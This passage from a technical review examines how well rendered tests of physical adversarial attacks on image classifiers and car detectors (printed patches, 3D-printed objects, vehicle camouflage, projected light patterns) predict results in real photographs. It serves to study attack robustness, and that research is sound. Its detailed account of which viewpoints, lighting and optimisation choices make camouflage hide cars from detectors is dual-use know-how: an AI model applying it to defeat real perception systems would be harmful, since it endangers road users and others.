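A tester can place the camera at the pose of an existing render, which leaves some placement error, or take the photograph first, estimate its pose and render the scene from there, which leaves some estimation error. Either method works for a patch. For an adversarial viewpoint, the tester usually has to start from the render, because photographs taken from arbitrary positions may rarely show a view on which the classifier fails.

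### Returning a camera to a given viewpoint

Photographers face the same task when they try to repeat an old photograph from its original viewpoint to show how a place has changed. In *Computational Re-Photography* (2010), Bae, Agarwala and Durand tested how well untrained people could do this by eye. Two people compared the camera's live view with a reference photograph, shown either beside it or blended with it, and neither person could find the original viewpoint.

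Six more people then tried to reproduce reference photographs in four indoor scenes. They used the camera that had taken the originals, so they didn't have to work out the focal length. For some scenes they saw a blend of the two images, and for others a 3D drawing of the current and intended cameras, updated every three seconds. The pixel difference from the reference was 30% lower with the drawing than with the blend, but people didn't take accurate photographs with either aid. Most struggled to tell whether they needed to move the camera or rotate it.

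Bae and colleagues also concluded that pixel difference was a poor measure of success, and measured the camera's distance from the true viewpoint instead. A photographer can make two images overlap well by turning the camera while still standing in the wrong place, because turning a camera by one degree shifts the image more than moving it a centimetre.

Their final tool guides the photographer as follows:

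1. The photographer takes one picture from about 20 degrees to the side of the intended viewpoint, and a second from a best guess of the viewpoint itself.
2. Software matches points between the two pictures and calculates their positions in 3D.
3. The photographer clicks six to eight of these points in the reference image, and the software works out where the original camera stood and what its focal length was.
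4. As the photographer moves, two arrows show which way to go, one on a plan seen from above and one on a plane facing the camera. The software also rotates the live image to match the reference, so the photographer can concentrate on position.

Software estimates the movement between two cameras from how differently near and far points shift. This estimate becomes unstable when the cameras are almost in the same place, as they are when the photographer reaches the intended position. The tool therefore measures both the current and the intended camera against the picture taken from 20 degrees away.

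Testing an attack is easier because the reconstruction already contains the scene's 3D structure and the intended pose. The tester still has to align the reconstruction with the room and follow the guidance by hand.

### Rendered failures recreated in a real room

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested their software, which searches rendered scenes for a vision model's mistakes, by positioning a real camera to match renders. They obtained a 3D model of a studio room and collected physical objects with matching 3D models, scanning some of the objects to make the models. They then ran the classifier ResNet-18 on renders of the objects in many positions and orientations. For each object, they picked five renders that it classified correctly and five that it misclassified.

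To recreate each render, they placed the object roughly by hand, then used an iOS app they had built to match the real view to the render more precisely. ResNet-18's predictions on the photograph and the render were both right or both wrong in 85% of cases.

Half of the renders were correct and half were wrong, so photographs unrelated to the renders would still have agreed with them 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

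κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value here is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7, so the renders predicted the photographs well, but not well enough to replace them.

An attacker mainly needs to know how often a photograph is misclassified when the render at the same pose is misclassified. Leclerc and colleagues report this rate separately for each object, but with five misclassified renders per object, one photograph changes the rate by 20 percentage points. They also count a photograph and render as agreeing when both get wrong labels, even if the labels differ, so the rate doesn't apply to an attack that needs one particular label.

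Agreement was better for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for the hammer and drill. Scanning tends to record reflections as part of the surface colour, so they stay in place when the camera moves. Leclerc and colleagues had already adjusted the materials by hand to reduce this problem, and they suggest that further tuning might raise agreement.

The other possible cause is leftover misalignment. Estimating each photograph's pose and rendering the scene again from that pose would show how many of the disagreements misalignment explains. ViewFool's poses might also reproduce less reliably than these, because its search optimises the loss and can settle on a narrow region. A search that samples ordinary poses is more likely to find wide failure regions, where a small placement error matters less.

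### Estimating the pose of a photograph

Testers who start from photographs can align the renders by hand. To check that their renders looked realistic, Alcorn, Li and colleagues, in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), used details such as a car's make, model and year to find about three internet photographs for each of their 3D models. They then turned the model to match each photograph. People who hadn't seen the photographs found it hard to tell the renders from real images. A classifier may still respond to differences that people overlook, so a test of an attack also has to compare the classifier's predictions on each pair.

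Software can estimate the pose instead. Bae and colleagues measured the accuracy of their method on synthetic images of a cube, for which they knew the true camera position. The last column gives the equivalent errors for a camera 1 m from the object.

| Test | Position error, as a share of camera distance | Error at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked points wrong by up to 2 pixels | 0.02–0.25% | 0.2–2.5 mm |
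| 3D coordinates wrong as well | About 3% | 3 cm |
| Same, without using parallel lines to locate the optical centre | About 50% | 50 cm |
| Focal length raised from 20 mm to 50 mm, with the camera moved back to match | 5%, rising to 9% | 5–9 cm |

The optical centre is the point where the lens's axis meets the image, and cropping moves it away from the middle of the picture. Software that has to estimate both this point and the camera's position can confuse the two, as the third row shows, because a change in one can look much like a change in the other. A tester should therefore calibrate the camera in advance and estimate the pose from uncropped photographs.

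These errors should be larger than those of a modern test. The method had only six clicked points and an unknown camera, whereas COLMAP can match a large number of points automatically. The pinhole formula gives a rough idea of what is possible. A photograph 1,600 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view has a focal length of about 1,386 pixels. Suppose the estimated position is 1 cm too far to one side, and the estimated direction compensates so that a point 1 m away stays where it was. A point 1.1 m away then moves by

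1386 × 0.01 × (1/1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 1.3 pixels

Software should detect errors well below 1 cm when it has hundreds of points at different depths, each located to within about a pixel. When the image is reduced to a classifier's 224-pixel input, the same displacement is only 0.2 pixels. The hardest errors to detect are therefore usually those that change the model's input least.

The estimated camera pose can misalign the object if most of the matched points lie in the background. If the pose aligns a wall 3 m away, a 1 cm error in camera position still shifts an object 1 m away by about 9 pixels in the full photograph, or 1.3 pixels in the classifier's input. Checking the alignment on the object itself would reveal this shift.

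### Exact poses with synthetic objects

Two images can have exactly the same pose when a computer generates both. Dong and colleagues compared NeRF renders with images of the original synthetic models in this way. They also attacked ten objects from Objectron videos and fooled ResNet-50 in every render, but they couldn't make the same comparison for these objects because they didn't have the true 3D models.

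The success rates on the renders and on the original models cover the same 100 synthetic objects, so they bound how often the two images of an object gave the same result. If the rates are p and r, the fraction of objects with matching results is between |p + r − 1| and 1 − |p − r|. The table gives these bounds for the settings that allowed both rotation and translation and for those that allowed only translation.

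| Classifier, motion and entropy weight | NeRF render | Original model | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, both, λ = 0 | 96% | 87% | 83–91% |
| ResNet-50, both, λ = 0.01 | 98% | 91% | 89–93% |
| ViT-B/16, both, λ = 0 | 91% | 77% | 68–86% |
| ViT-B/16, both, λ = 0.01 | 92% | 88% | 80–96% |
| ResNet-50, translation, λ = 0 | 60% | 44% | 4–84% |
| ResNet-50, translation, λ = 0.01 | 67% | 46% | 13–79% |
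| ViT-B/16, translation, λ = 0 | 55% | 31% | 14–76% |
| ViT-B/16, translation, λ = 0.01 | 59% | 32% | 9–73% |

When the camera could rotate and move, the attack succeeded on nearly every object, so the photograph and render results could have differed on only a few. ResNet-50 at λ = 0.01 must have given the same result for both on at least 89 of the 100 objects. With translation alone, the averages give little information about how often the two results matched on individual objects. The translation-only settings are also the ones where the gap grew with λ, contrary to the paper's general argument.

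An attack can succeed on a NeRF reconstruction but fail on the original model. In one printed example, ResNet-50 labelled the NeRF render of a street sign a spatula, with 41% confidence, but recognised the original model from the same pose as a street sign, with 12% confidence. In another example, the attack counts as a success on both images, because ResNet-50 called a forklift a rocking chair in the render and a folding chair in the image of the original model.

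Checking average reconstruction quality would not have revealed the problem with the street sign. Dong and colleagues list each object's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of how closely the NeRF's renders match the true images. The median is 33.5 decibels, equivalent to a typical error of about five brightness levels out of 255. All three street signs in the dataset score slightly or well above the median. PSNR averages over pixels, so a small flaw that affects the classifier may barely lower it.

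### Embedding a patch from a single view

An attacker designs a patch on one flat image, so testing it in a reconstructed scene requires the extra step of placing it in 3D. The anchor image alone doesn't determine where the patch lies in space. For example, a layer of colour floating in front of a stop sign could look perfect from the anchor view but appear to slide off the sign when the camera moves. The patch would then seem to have a different pose tolerance in renders than it has in print.

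Yuan and Zhang handle this in AdvScene with a method called Adversarial Patch-to-Scene Embedding (APSE). It starts from a 3DGS reconstruction of the clean scene, the anchor image with the patch added, and a mask that marks the patch's outline:

1. Select the existing blobs that form the object's surface behind the mask. Let their colour and opacity change, but keep their positions and shapes fixed.
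2. Fit a plane to the nearest surface inside the mask and place many new blobs on it, coloured to match the patch. These supply fine detail that the original blobs may be too large or sparse to show.
3. Adjust both sets until the render from the anchor view matches the patched image inside the mask and the clean scene outside it.
4. Render the scene from other views. Penalise changes in colour outside the area that the patch's blobs should cover, as well as any stray opacity there.
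5. After each update, limit how far the new blobs can slide along the surface or drift away from it.

The method minimises a weighted sum of five errors:

L = λ₁ · L_patch + λ₂ · L_keep + λ₃ · L_colour + λ₄ · L_opacity + λ₅ · L_surface

L_patch is the average pixel difference between the render and the patched anchor image inside the mask, and L_keep is the difference between the render and the clean scene outside the mask. L_colour and L_opacity are the penalties from the other views, and L_surface penalises distance from the surface. The calculation uses no patched images from other views, so the validation photographs are a fair test of the patch's appearance away from the anchor.

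In an experiment that switched off one component at a time, leaving the new blobs unoptimised raised the error inside the patch from 0.127 to 0.333 but lowered the depth error in other views from 0.124 to 0.046. The new blobs are therefore essential for reproducing the pattern, but they seem to make the surface less accurate. Switching off surface attachment involved a similar but much smaller trade-off, slightly improving the anchor view but increasing the depth error to 0.135.

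### AdvScene's physical validation

Yuan and Zhang tested the method on seven scenes, each with one target. The targets were three traffic signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book. They had about 305 images per scene on average. For each scene, they reconstructed the clean object, designed a patch to make a Vision Transformer (ViT) give one chosen label, and embedded the patch in the reconstruction. They also printed the patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions. They then estimated the pose of each photograph and rendered the patched scene from that pose.

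For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto the clean render from the same pose. This overlay uses the same reconstruction and patch as AdvScene, so its errors relative to AdvScene come from how it places the patch in the image. The table gives the attack success rate for each range of distance and viewing angle.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
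|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
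| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The largest difference is at close range and steep angles, where the printed patch almost never worked but the overlay predicted success in about 60% of views. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can keep the patch looking as it does from the front at angles where a real patch would look narrow and distorted. A rate as low as 0.19% implies a sample of at least 500 photographs.

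At 1–3 m, however, the printed patch succeeded in 67% of photographs beyond 45 degrees, more often than it did from nearly head-on. Angle alone can't explain why success is near zero in one bin and so high in the next. The two bins may contain photographs of mostly different objects, since each object had its own patch, anchor view and set of photographs. Results for each object would show whether the patches work better at steep angles from further away.

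Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated the attack by 15 to 17 percentage points. The overlay underestimated it by 11 to 12 points, so it was slightly more accurate in both distant bins. Yuan and Zhang suggest that reconstruction and pose errors matter more at that distance because the object fills fewer pixels. They therefore base their main conclusions about the simulated sweeps on near and medium distances.

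The validation covers seven objects and one classifier, with patches designed to produce a chosen label. The sweeps also include detectors, other classifiers and patches designed to produce any wrong label. Those attacks have no matched photographs, so the agreement between photographs and renders may not extend to them.

### What matching averages can hide

Yuan and Zhang summarise the validation with a consistency score:

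consistency = 1 − |ASR in renders − ASR in photographs|

Over all views, AdvScene scores 99.30% and the overlay 93.54%. Each score compares two averages, so an overestimate in one group of views can cancel an underestimate in another. The overlay's score is high despite a 60-point error at close range and steep angles because its predictions were too low in six of the eight bins.

Averaging the absolute errors of the eight bins, with equal weight, keeps overestimates in some bins from cancelling underestimates in others. The average error is 6.3 percentage points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the overlay. On this measure, the overlay is barely better than predicting the overall physical rate, 45.26%, in every bin, which gives an average error of 20.5 points even though its consistency over all views is 100%.

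Errors can also cancel within a bin. The table shows two invented sets of 100 matched pairs. In both sets, the attack succeeds in 46% of renders and 45% of photographs.

| Result | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in both images | 44 | 21 |
| Only in the render | 2 | 25 |
| Only in the photograph | 1 | 24 |
| In neither | 53 | 30 |
| Consistency | 99% | 99% |
| Agreement between paired images | 97% | 51% |
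| Cohen's kappa | 0.94 | 0.01 |

In set B, the render predicts the photograph no better than chance, although the averages are almost equal. The consistency score is the highest agreement that the two averages allow. With AdvScene's overall rates of 45.96% and 45.26%, paired images could agree anywhere from 9% to 99% of the time. The close match in several bins makes the lower end unlikely, but it doesn't establish how often the pairs agree. At 1–3 m and 15–45 degrees, consistency is 96%, but renders and photographs would agree only about 50% of the time if their results were unrelated.

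Yuan and Zhang had matched pairs, so they could have counted agreements. Plotting the disagreements by pose would also help identify their cause. Suppose an attack works within 20 degrees of the anchor, and the estimated angle is wrong by at most 1 degree. Estimation error can then cause disagreements only in photographs taken within 1 degree of −20 or +20 degrees. If the photographs are spread evenly from −40 to +40 degrees, that is at most 5% of them. Disagreements well inside the 20-degree limit must have another cause, such as the reconstruction or the printing.

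A tester who wants to know how often a patch works on a road needs only accurate average success rates for the relevant distances and angles, which AdvScene provides reasonably well at up to 3 m. Agreement between each photograph and its render matters when the attack depends on one intended pose, or when the tester uses a render to explain why the attack failed in a particular photograph.

### Splitting the simulation-to-physical gap

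The simulation-to-physical gap is the difference between an attack's success in renders at the intended poses and its success in photographs taken by a real camera. Two intermediate steps divide it into parts. Let

- A be the success rate in renders from the intended poses,
- B the rate in renders from the camera's actual poses,
- C the rate in flawless images of the real scene from those actual poses, with the patch in its digital colours, and
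- D the rate in the photographs.

Then

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

A − B is the effect of pose error, and B − C is the effect of reconstruction. C − D includes the effects of printing and of the camera, such as sensor noise, blur and the phone's image processing. The effect of lighting counts toward B − C if the scene model stores the lighting wrongly, but toward C − D if the lighting changes between the photographs used for reconstruction and those used for the test.

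| Part of the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pose (A − B) | ViewFool and AdvScene simulated pose errors in renders, but did not use errors measured from a real camera |
| Reconstruction (B − C) | ViewFool found 4–14 points when the camera could rotate and move, and 16–27 with translation alone, for synthetic objects only |
| Printing and sensor (C − D) | Neither study measured this separately |
| Reconstruction, printing and sensor together (B − D) | AdvScene found 0.7 points overall, and between −5 and +17 in individual bins |

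AdvScene's figures also include errors in embedding the patch and estimating the pose. 3DB comes closer to measuring the whole gap because its photographs include any remaining placement error, but it reports agreement on correctness instead of attack success. ViewFool's video test has photographs from around the intended pose, but without each frame's pose, the contribution of each term to the orange's 0% is unknown.

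The shares of a failure attributed to pose error and to appearance can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose an attack works within 10 degrees of the intended pose in renders but only within 3 degrees in reality, and the camera is 5 degrees off. The render from the actual pose still succeeds, so the calculation above attributes the whole failure to appearance. If the tester had first photographed the object from the intended pose, the attack would have worked, and the whole failure would have been attributed to pose error. Both attributions are correct, because the attack would have worked with either problem alone.

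Matched pairs of photographs and renders at several distances from the intended pose would show this. A tester could aim for the intended pose, estimate the actual pose of each photograph, and render the scene from both poses. This would give A, B and D from the same session, along with the real distribution of camera error.

The effect of printing is harder to isolate with renders. Many attackers use a non-printability score, which Hull and colleagues define as the product of a colour's distances from a set of printable colours, so it is zero whenever the colour matches one of them. The score predicts whether a printer can reproduce the colour, but doesn't measure how much printing lowers the attack's success rate. To measure this, a tester could put the camera on a tripod, photograph the object with and without the printed patch, then paste the digital patch into the clean photograph over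 the same outline. The pose and background would be identical in the composite and the photograph of the printed patch, so a difference in the model's output would come from the printed patch's colours, its surface or the way the camera recorded it.

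## Fabricated objects and textures tested from many physical viewpoints

An attacker who paints a car or prints an object can't choose where the cameras will be, so a physical test needs photographs from all around the object. The measured success rate depends on which viewpoints the tester photographs, just as the rate for a video clip depends on how the tester moves the camera.

### 3D-printed objects

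*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), also tested two 3D-printed objects against the classifier Inception-v3. One was a turtle with a texture designed to produce the label "rifle", and the other was a baseball designed to produce "espresso". Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

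| Object | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects in every photograph. The attack therefore raised the misclassification rate by 98 percentage points for the turtle and 90 for the baseball. Many of the wrong labels other than the attack's target were close to it, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball.

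The baseball's 59% rate is well below the 83.4% that the same method averaged in renders. The attack may have lost much of its effectiveness in the move to a physical object, or the printed texture may have been below average to begin with. Simulated rates varied widely, and a texture one standard deviation below the mean would score about 62%, so the baseball's texture could have lost almost nothing in printing. The paper gives no simulated rates for the two printed textures, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

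The photographs also probably show easier viewpoints than the renders. Inception-v3 recognised the unaltered objects in only 68.8% of simulated poses, which could include any rotation, but it recognised the unaltered prints in every photograph. Some of this difference may come from using different objects, but a person walking around a printed object also takes few photographs from directly underneath. Athalye and colleagues avoid calling the photographed viewpoints random because they didn't sample them from a defined distribution.

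The photographs vary in viewpoint, lighting and background together, and the printed colours differ from the digital ones, so the 18 photographs in which the turtle missed its chosen label can't be attributed to camera pose. The optimisation allowed for large changes in appearance, including brightness from half to double the original and separate errors in each colour channel. Its range of camera distances was much narrower, from 2.5 to 3 units, which changes the object's apparent size by only 20%. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the turtle would perform from across a room.

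### Where vehicle camouflage fails

Later work on many-view attacks has focused on patterns that hide cars from detectors. These patterns usually cover the bodywork but not the windows and wheels, so the share of the visible car they cover varies with the viewpoint.

Lou and colleagues mapped detections against azimuth and pitch for three earlier camouflage methods, all of which used EOT. The methods failed at similar viewing angles. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the car's shape and the parts left uncovered, which make it hard for any pattern to work from some views.

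Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, found a similar pattern in the driving simulator CARLA. Every camouflage they tested worked well from the front, the rear and above, but most earlier camouflages became much weaker when the camera was low and faced the side of the car, because more of the uncovered surface is visible from there.

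Success rates on renders and photographs can differ simply because the two sets have different mixes of viewpoints. Suppose a pattern succeeds in 90% of front and rear views but only 60% of side views. If half the renders are side views, the simulated success rate is 75%. If 80% of the photographs are side views, the physical rate is 66%, even if every photograph gives the same result as a render from the same viewpoint.

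Liu and colleagues designed three parts of their method partly to keep a pattern working as the view changes:

- A smoothness penalty (total variation) discourages fine detail, which a distant or oblique camera would lose.
- A visibility filter changes only the parts of the texture that the current view shows. Without it, the smoothness penalty gradually wears away the pattern on the hidden side of the car.
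- Texture dropout hides random blocks of the pattern during optimisation, so that the attack can't depend on one small area that another view may not show.

The table gives the attack success rate in CARLA when each part is removed. An attack counts as successful if the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%.

| Version | Detectors used in optimisation | Convolutional detectors | Transformer detectors |
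|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| No smoothness penalty | 63.7% | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| No visibility filter | 66.6% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| No texture dropout | 70.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |

Smoothness matters more here than in AdvScene, where raising the weight of a similar penalty helped only modestly. But the two experiments also differ in scale, since one covers a whole car and the other a small patch. Liu and colleagues also removed the penalty entirely, while Yuan and Zhang varied its weight.

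### How R-PGA changes the scene and the objective

Lou and colleagues designed R-PGA to correct two faults in earlier camouflage: inaccurate simulation and an objective that considers only average performance.

In standard 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), colours can change with viewing direction. An optimiser can use this to give the same piece of bodywork one pattern from the left and another from the right, so the renders would overstate how many viewpoints a single printed pattern can cover. R-PGA instead gives each Gaussian a fixed surface colour, stores the lighting separately, and lets the optimiser change only the surface colour.

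Lou and colleagues separate colour from lighting only for the car. When they tried this across the whole scene, the reconstruction collapsed because few photographs covered the outer parts. They instead use an image-translation model to produce a background that matches the lighting on the car.

The objective also pays more attention to difficult conditions. R-PGA divides the range of pitch, azimuth, distance and lighting into bins and keeps a difficulty score sᵢ for each. After testing the pattern in bin i and recording the loss Lᵢ, which is high when the detector still finds the car, it updates the score:

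new sᵢ = 0.5 · old sᵢ + 0.5 · Lᵢ

It then chooses the next bin with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

All scores start at 10, so the program tends to visit untested bins early on. After ten visits, the starting value contributes only about 0.01 to a bin's score.

Lou and colleagues show that sampling in this way follows the gradient of

τ · log Σᵢ exp(Lᵢ/τ)

provided that the scores equal the current losses. This quantity is never lower than the largest loss, so reducing it also reduces a limit on the worst case. How closely it follows the worst case depends on τ, because it can exceed the largest loss by up to τ times the logarithm of the number of bins.

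The paper sets τ = 1, which probably makes the method closer to an average than to a worst-case search. If the loss for a bin is the detector's confidence in one image, it lies between 0 and 1, so the hardest bin is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as the easiest. With 1,000 bins, the limit could exceed the largest loss by up to 6.9, far more than the whole range of the loss. Lowering τ to 0.1 would raise the maximum ratio between the hardest and easiest bins to about 22,000, but the search might then neglect all but the hardest bins.

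The simulated results fit this reading. Lou and colleagues tested each version on 4,320 CARLA images, covering 18 azimuths, 10 pitch angles, four distances and six kinds of weather. The table gives the average precision over six detectors, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Version of R-PGA | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.068 |
| Without difficulty-based sampling | 0.097 |
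| Without the generated background | 0.107 |
| Without separate surface colour and lighting | 0.126 |

The more accurate scene model contributed more on average than the new objective, but an average can't show whether the objective removed the worst failures. Plots of the loss over pitch and azimuth look flatter for R-PGA than for its rivals, but they average over distance, weather and detectors, so they could hide a failure that occurs at only one distance.

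### Photographs of model cars

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues applied each pattern to a 1:24 model car and photographed it from all sides, at pitch angles of 30 and 60 degrees. The camera was 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 m from a full-size car. They took about 1,200 photographs per pattern, divided among strong, normal and low light.

The R-PGA paper compares its method with five earlier ones, DTA, ACTIVE, GCAC, GRAC and RAUCA-E2E. The table gives the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector R-PGA was optimised against.

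| Pattern | CARLA images | All photographs | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GRAC | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GCAC | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

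The detector's score for the car with R-PGA is much higher in photographs than in CARLA, but the score for the unaltered car rises even more. R-PGA therefore lowers the score by more in the photographs (0.63) than in CARLA (0.50), but by a smaller proportion (69% compared with 96%). Whether the attack appears stronger or weaker in the physical test than in simulation depends on how the comparison accounts for the unaltered car's score.

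The baselines differ because the CARLA images are harder than the photographs. The CARLA set includes fog, darkness, distances of up to 20 m and views from directly overhead, all of which can cause a detector to miss an ordinary car. The photographs leave out the steepest and shallowest pitch angles and the longest distances. A fairer comparison would use only the CARLA images with angles and distances similar to those in the photographs.

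The ranking of the methods in CARLA carries over only partly to the photographs. ACTIVE moves from fifth place to second, while the other five keep their relative order. The simulated ranking is uncertain because the paper lists the same CARLA scores for YOLOv3 under different method names in another table. Lou and colleagues report that R-PGA leads its best rival by 6.1 points in the photographs, but they compare it with RAUCA-E2E. Its lead over ACTIVE is 4.4 points.

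Lighting strongly affects some patterns. GCAC's score rises from 0.23 in normal light to 0.82 in low light, while the unaltered car's score hardly changes. If the camera positions were similar in all three lighting conditions, the light must have changed how the pattern looked to the detector. Tests in normal light alone would have shown GCAC to be almost as good as R-PGA.

The published results for the photographs are broken down by lighting but averaged over viewpoint, so they show that R-PGA works on average around the model car, but not whether it removed the weak viewpoints that motivated its objective. The photographs number about 1,200 across three lighting conditions and two pitch angles. That is roughly 200 per combination, which would be enough to plot success against azimuth with lighting and pitch held constant.

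The physical test also uses a detector that R-PGA was optimised against. In CARLA, the same pattern had less effect on two stronger models, lowering DINO's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. The attack may work from a narrower range of viewpoints against these two models than against YOLOv3.

Liu and colleagues tested their camouflage on a 1:18 model car and reported success rates for each detector family, which can be compared directly with their simulated rates.

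| Detectors | CARLA | Photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in optimisation | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.1 points |
| Convolutional | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.3 |
| Transformer | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.4 |

The drop is similar for all three groups, which suggests that something changed the images for every detector, such as the viewpoints, the lighting or the printed colours. If the pattern had mainly lost its ability to transfer between models, the drop should have been smaller for the detectors used in optimisation.

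Liu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to CARLA's scenes, which don't reproduce the places where they took the photographs. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The photographs varied in angle, distance and surroundings, and the printed material was also new, so the results can't show how much of the drop, if any, came from pose. The description of the test doesn't give the number of photographs or their distribution over angles. A larger share of low side views could have caused a drop of this size even if CARLA's scenes had matched the real places.

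The CARLA images covered eight distances from 5 to 40 m, six elevations from 0 to 50 degrees and 36 azimuths. Photographing the model car from a sample of the same positions, with distances divided by 18, would remove the difference in viewpoints. Rendering the model car in its real surroundings, which Liu and colleagues propose as future work, would then test their explanation.

Model cars make it practical to photograph every side, but their small scale magnifies errors. At 1:24, a 1 cm error in camera position corresponds to 24 cm around a full-size car. A printed dot 0.1 mm wide corresponds to one 2.4 mm wide, so the printer reproduces less of the pattern's fine detail than it could on a real car. The short camera distances can also put part of the model out of focus. Because these effects differ from those on a road, a rate measured on a model car isn't necessarily closer to the rate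 on a real car than a simulated rate is.

### Projected patterns and a moving camera

An attacker can target a classifier by projecting a pattern onto an ordinary object. The pattern needs no printing, but like a printed texture it stays in place while the camera moves. The tester can replace it with plain grey light, without touching the camera, to take a clean photograph from exactly the same pose. This makes projectors well suited to separating the effect of viewpoint from other causes.

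In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested projected patterns on ten objects. They optimised each pattern for one camera position, using a neural network that predicts how projected light will look from there. They photographed each object with seven camera settings and gave the images to three classifiers. Five settings were viewing angles: the original, and 15 and 30 degrees to either side of it. The other two changed the focal length by 5 mm, which alters the camera's intrinsics but not its pose.

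CAPAA attacks several classifiers with one pattern of light, while the earlier method SPAA attacks one classifier at a time. CAPAA also uses an attention map to concentrate the light on the parts of the object that matter most to the classifiers. This should make the attack more tolerant of pose changes, because light on the background can end up hidden behind the object or outside the frame when the camera moves. The table gives the share of photographs with a wrong label, averaged over all seven settings and four limits on how visible the pattern could be.

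| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SPAA | 64.68% |
| CAPAA, one classifier at a time | 61.75% |
| CAPAA without the attention map | 82.02% |
| CAPAA | 82.02% |

The attention map made the patterns less visible but did not change the average success rate. The whole improvement in that rate came from optimising against several classifiers together. Ten objects, seven settings and three classifiers give 210 results for each visibility limit, but some of the reported percentages fit a count out of 630 and not one out of 210. This suggests that Li and colleagues scored each single-classifier pattern against all three classifiers. If so, part of SPAA's lower score reflects its failure to transfer between classifiers rather than any effect of the camera.

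Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on a teddy bear with four classifiers, which shows the camera's effect more clearly. CAPAA succeeded in 93.75% of cases from the original camera position but in only 48.75% on average across several camera settings. SPAA's rate fell from 35.94% to 15.31%. The individual CAPAA rates are all multiples of 20%, which implies five settings. If the original position was one of them, CAPAA succeeded in about 37.5% of cases at the other four.

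The object, projector and method stayed the same, so most of this 45-point drop must come from changing the camera. The comparison covers only one object and may combine changes in angle with changes in focal length, but it measures the camera's effect more directly than the tests on model cars do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CAPAA isn't fully independent of pose, because it doesn't combine losses from several camera positions during optimisation.

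In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) photograph a scene from 18 positions under several projected patterns and fit a Gaussian splatting model that includes the projector as well as the camera. They then optimise one pattern for its average effect on three classifiers across all 18 views. They chose 18 because the projected light interferes with matching points between photographs, which can make COLMAP fail when there are too many views.

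They tested the patterns on five scenes, each photographed from 20 new positions. At each position, they projected every method's pattern before moving the camera, so the viewpoints were the same for all methods. The rates for VIPA and CAPAA are each based on 900 results across three classifiers and three visibility limits.

| Method | Views used in optimisation | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
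|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 1 | 58.33% | 7.22% |
| CAPAA | 1 | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA, one classifier at a time | 18 | 67.11% | 21.78% |
| VIPA | 18 | 74.89% | 32.00% |

CAPAA's rate is 25 points lower here than in its own paper, but the difference can't be attributed to more demanding viewpoints, because the two tests used different objects and classifiers and the patterns here were fainter. VIPA also replaces the neural network that CAPAA uses to predict the camera's image, so its lead over CAPAA may come partly from a better simulation.

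A separate experiment on three other scenes changed only the number of views used in optimisation. Going from one view to five raised the success rate from 50.74% to 68.52% for attacks aiming for any wrong label, and from 10.18% to 20.74% for those aiming for a chosen label. The patterns also became slightly more visible, with the average colour difference rising from about 1.45 to 1.53 for any wrong label. Because this compares photographs with photographs, not with renders, it is good evidence that optimising over several camera positions helps an attack work from new ones.

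The absolute success rates are less certain because Han and colleagues don't subtract errors the classifier makes without an attack. They treat the label each classifier gives most often across the clean views as correct. If the classifier gives another label from an awkward angle, even under plain grey light, that angle counts as a success for every method. The 50.74% rate for a pattern optimised for a single view may therefore include such errors. Attacks that aim for a chosen label avoid most of this problem, since a classifier rarely gives that label by accident.

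The paper lists the position of each test view for an attack on an envelope. The camera ranged from 57 degrees to the left to 47 degrees to the right, but only from 2 degrees down to 18 degrees up, and its distance only from 63 to 75 cm. The test therefore covers a wide range of horizontal angles but provides little evidence about changes in distance or height. Plotting success against horizontal angle would show where the pattern stops working, which a single average over the 20 views can't do.

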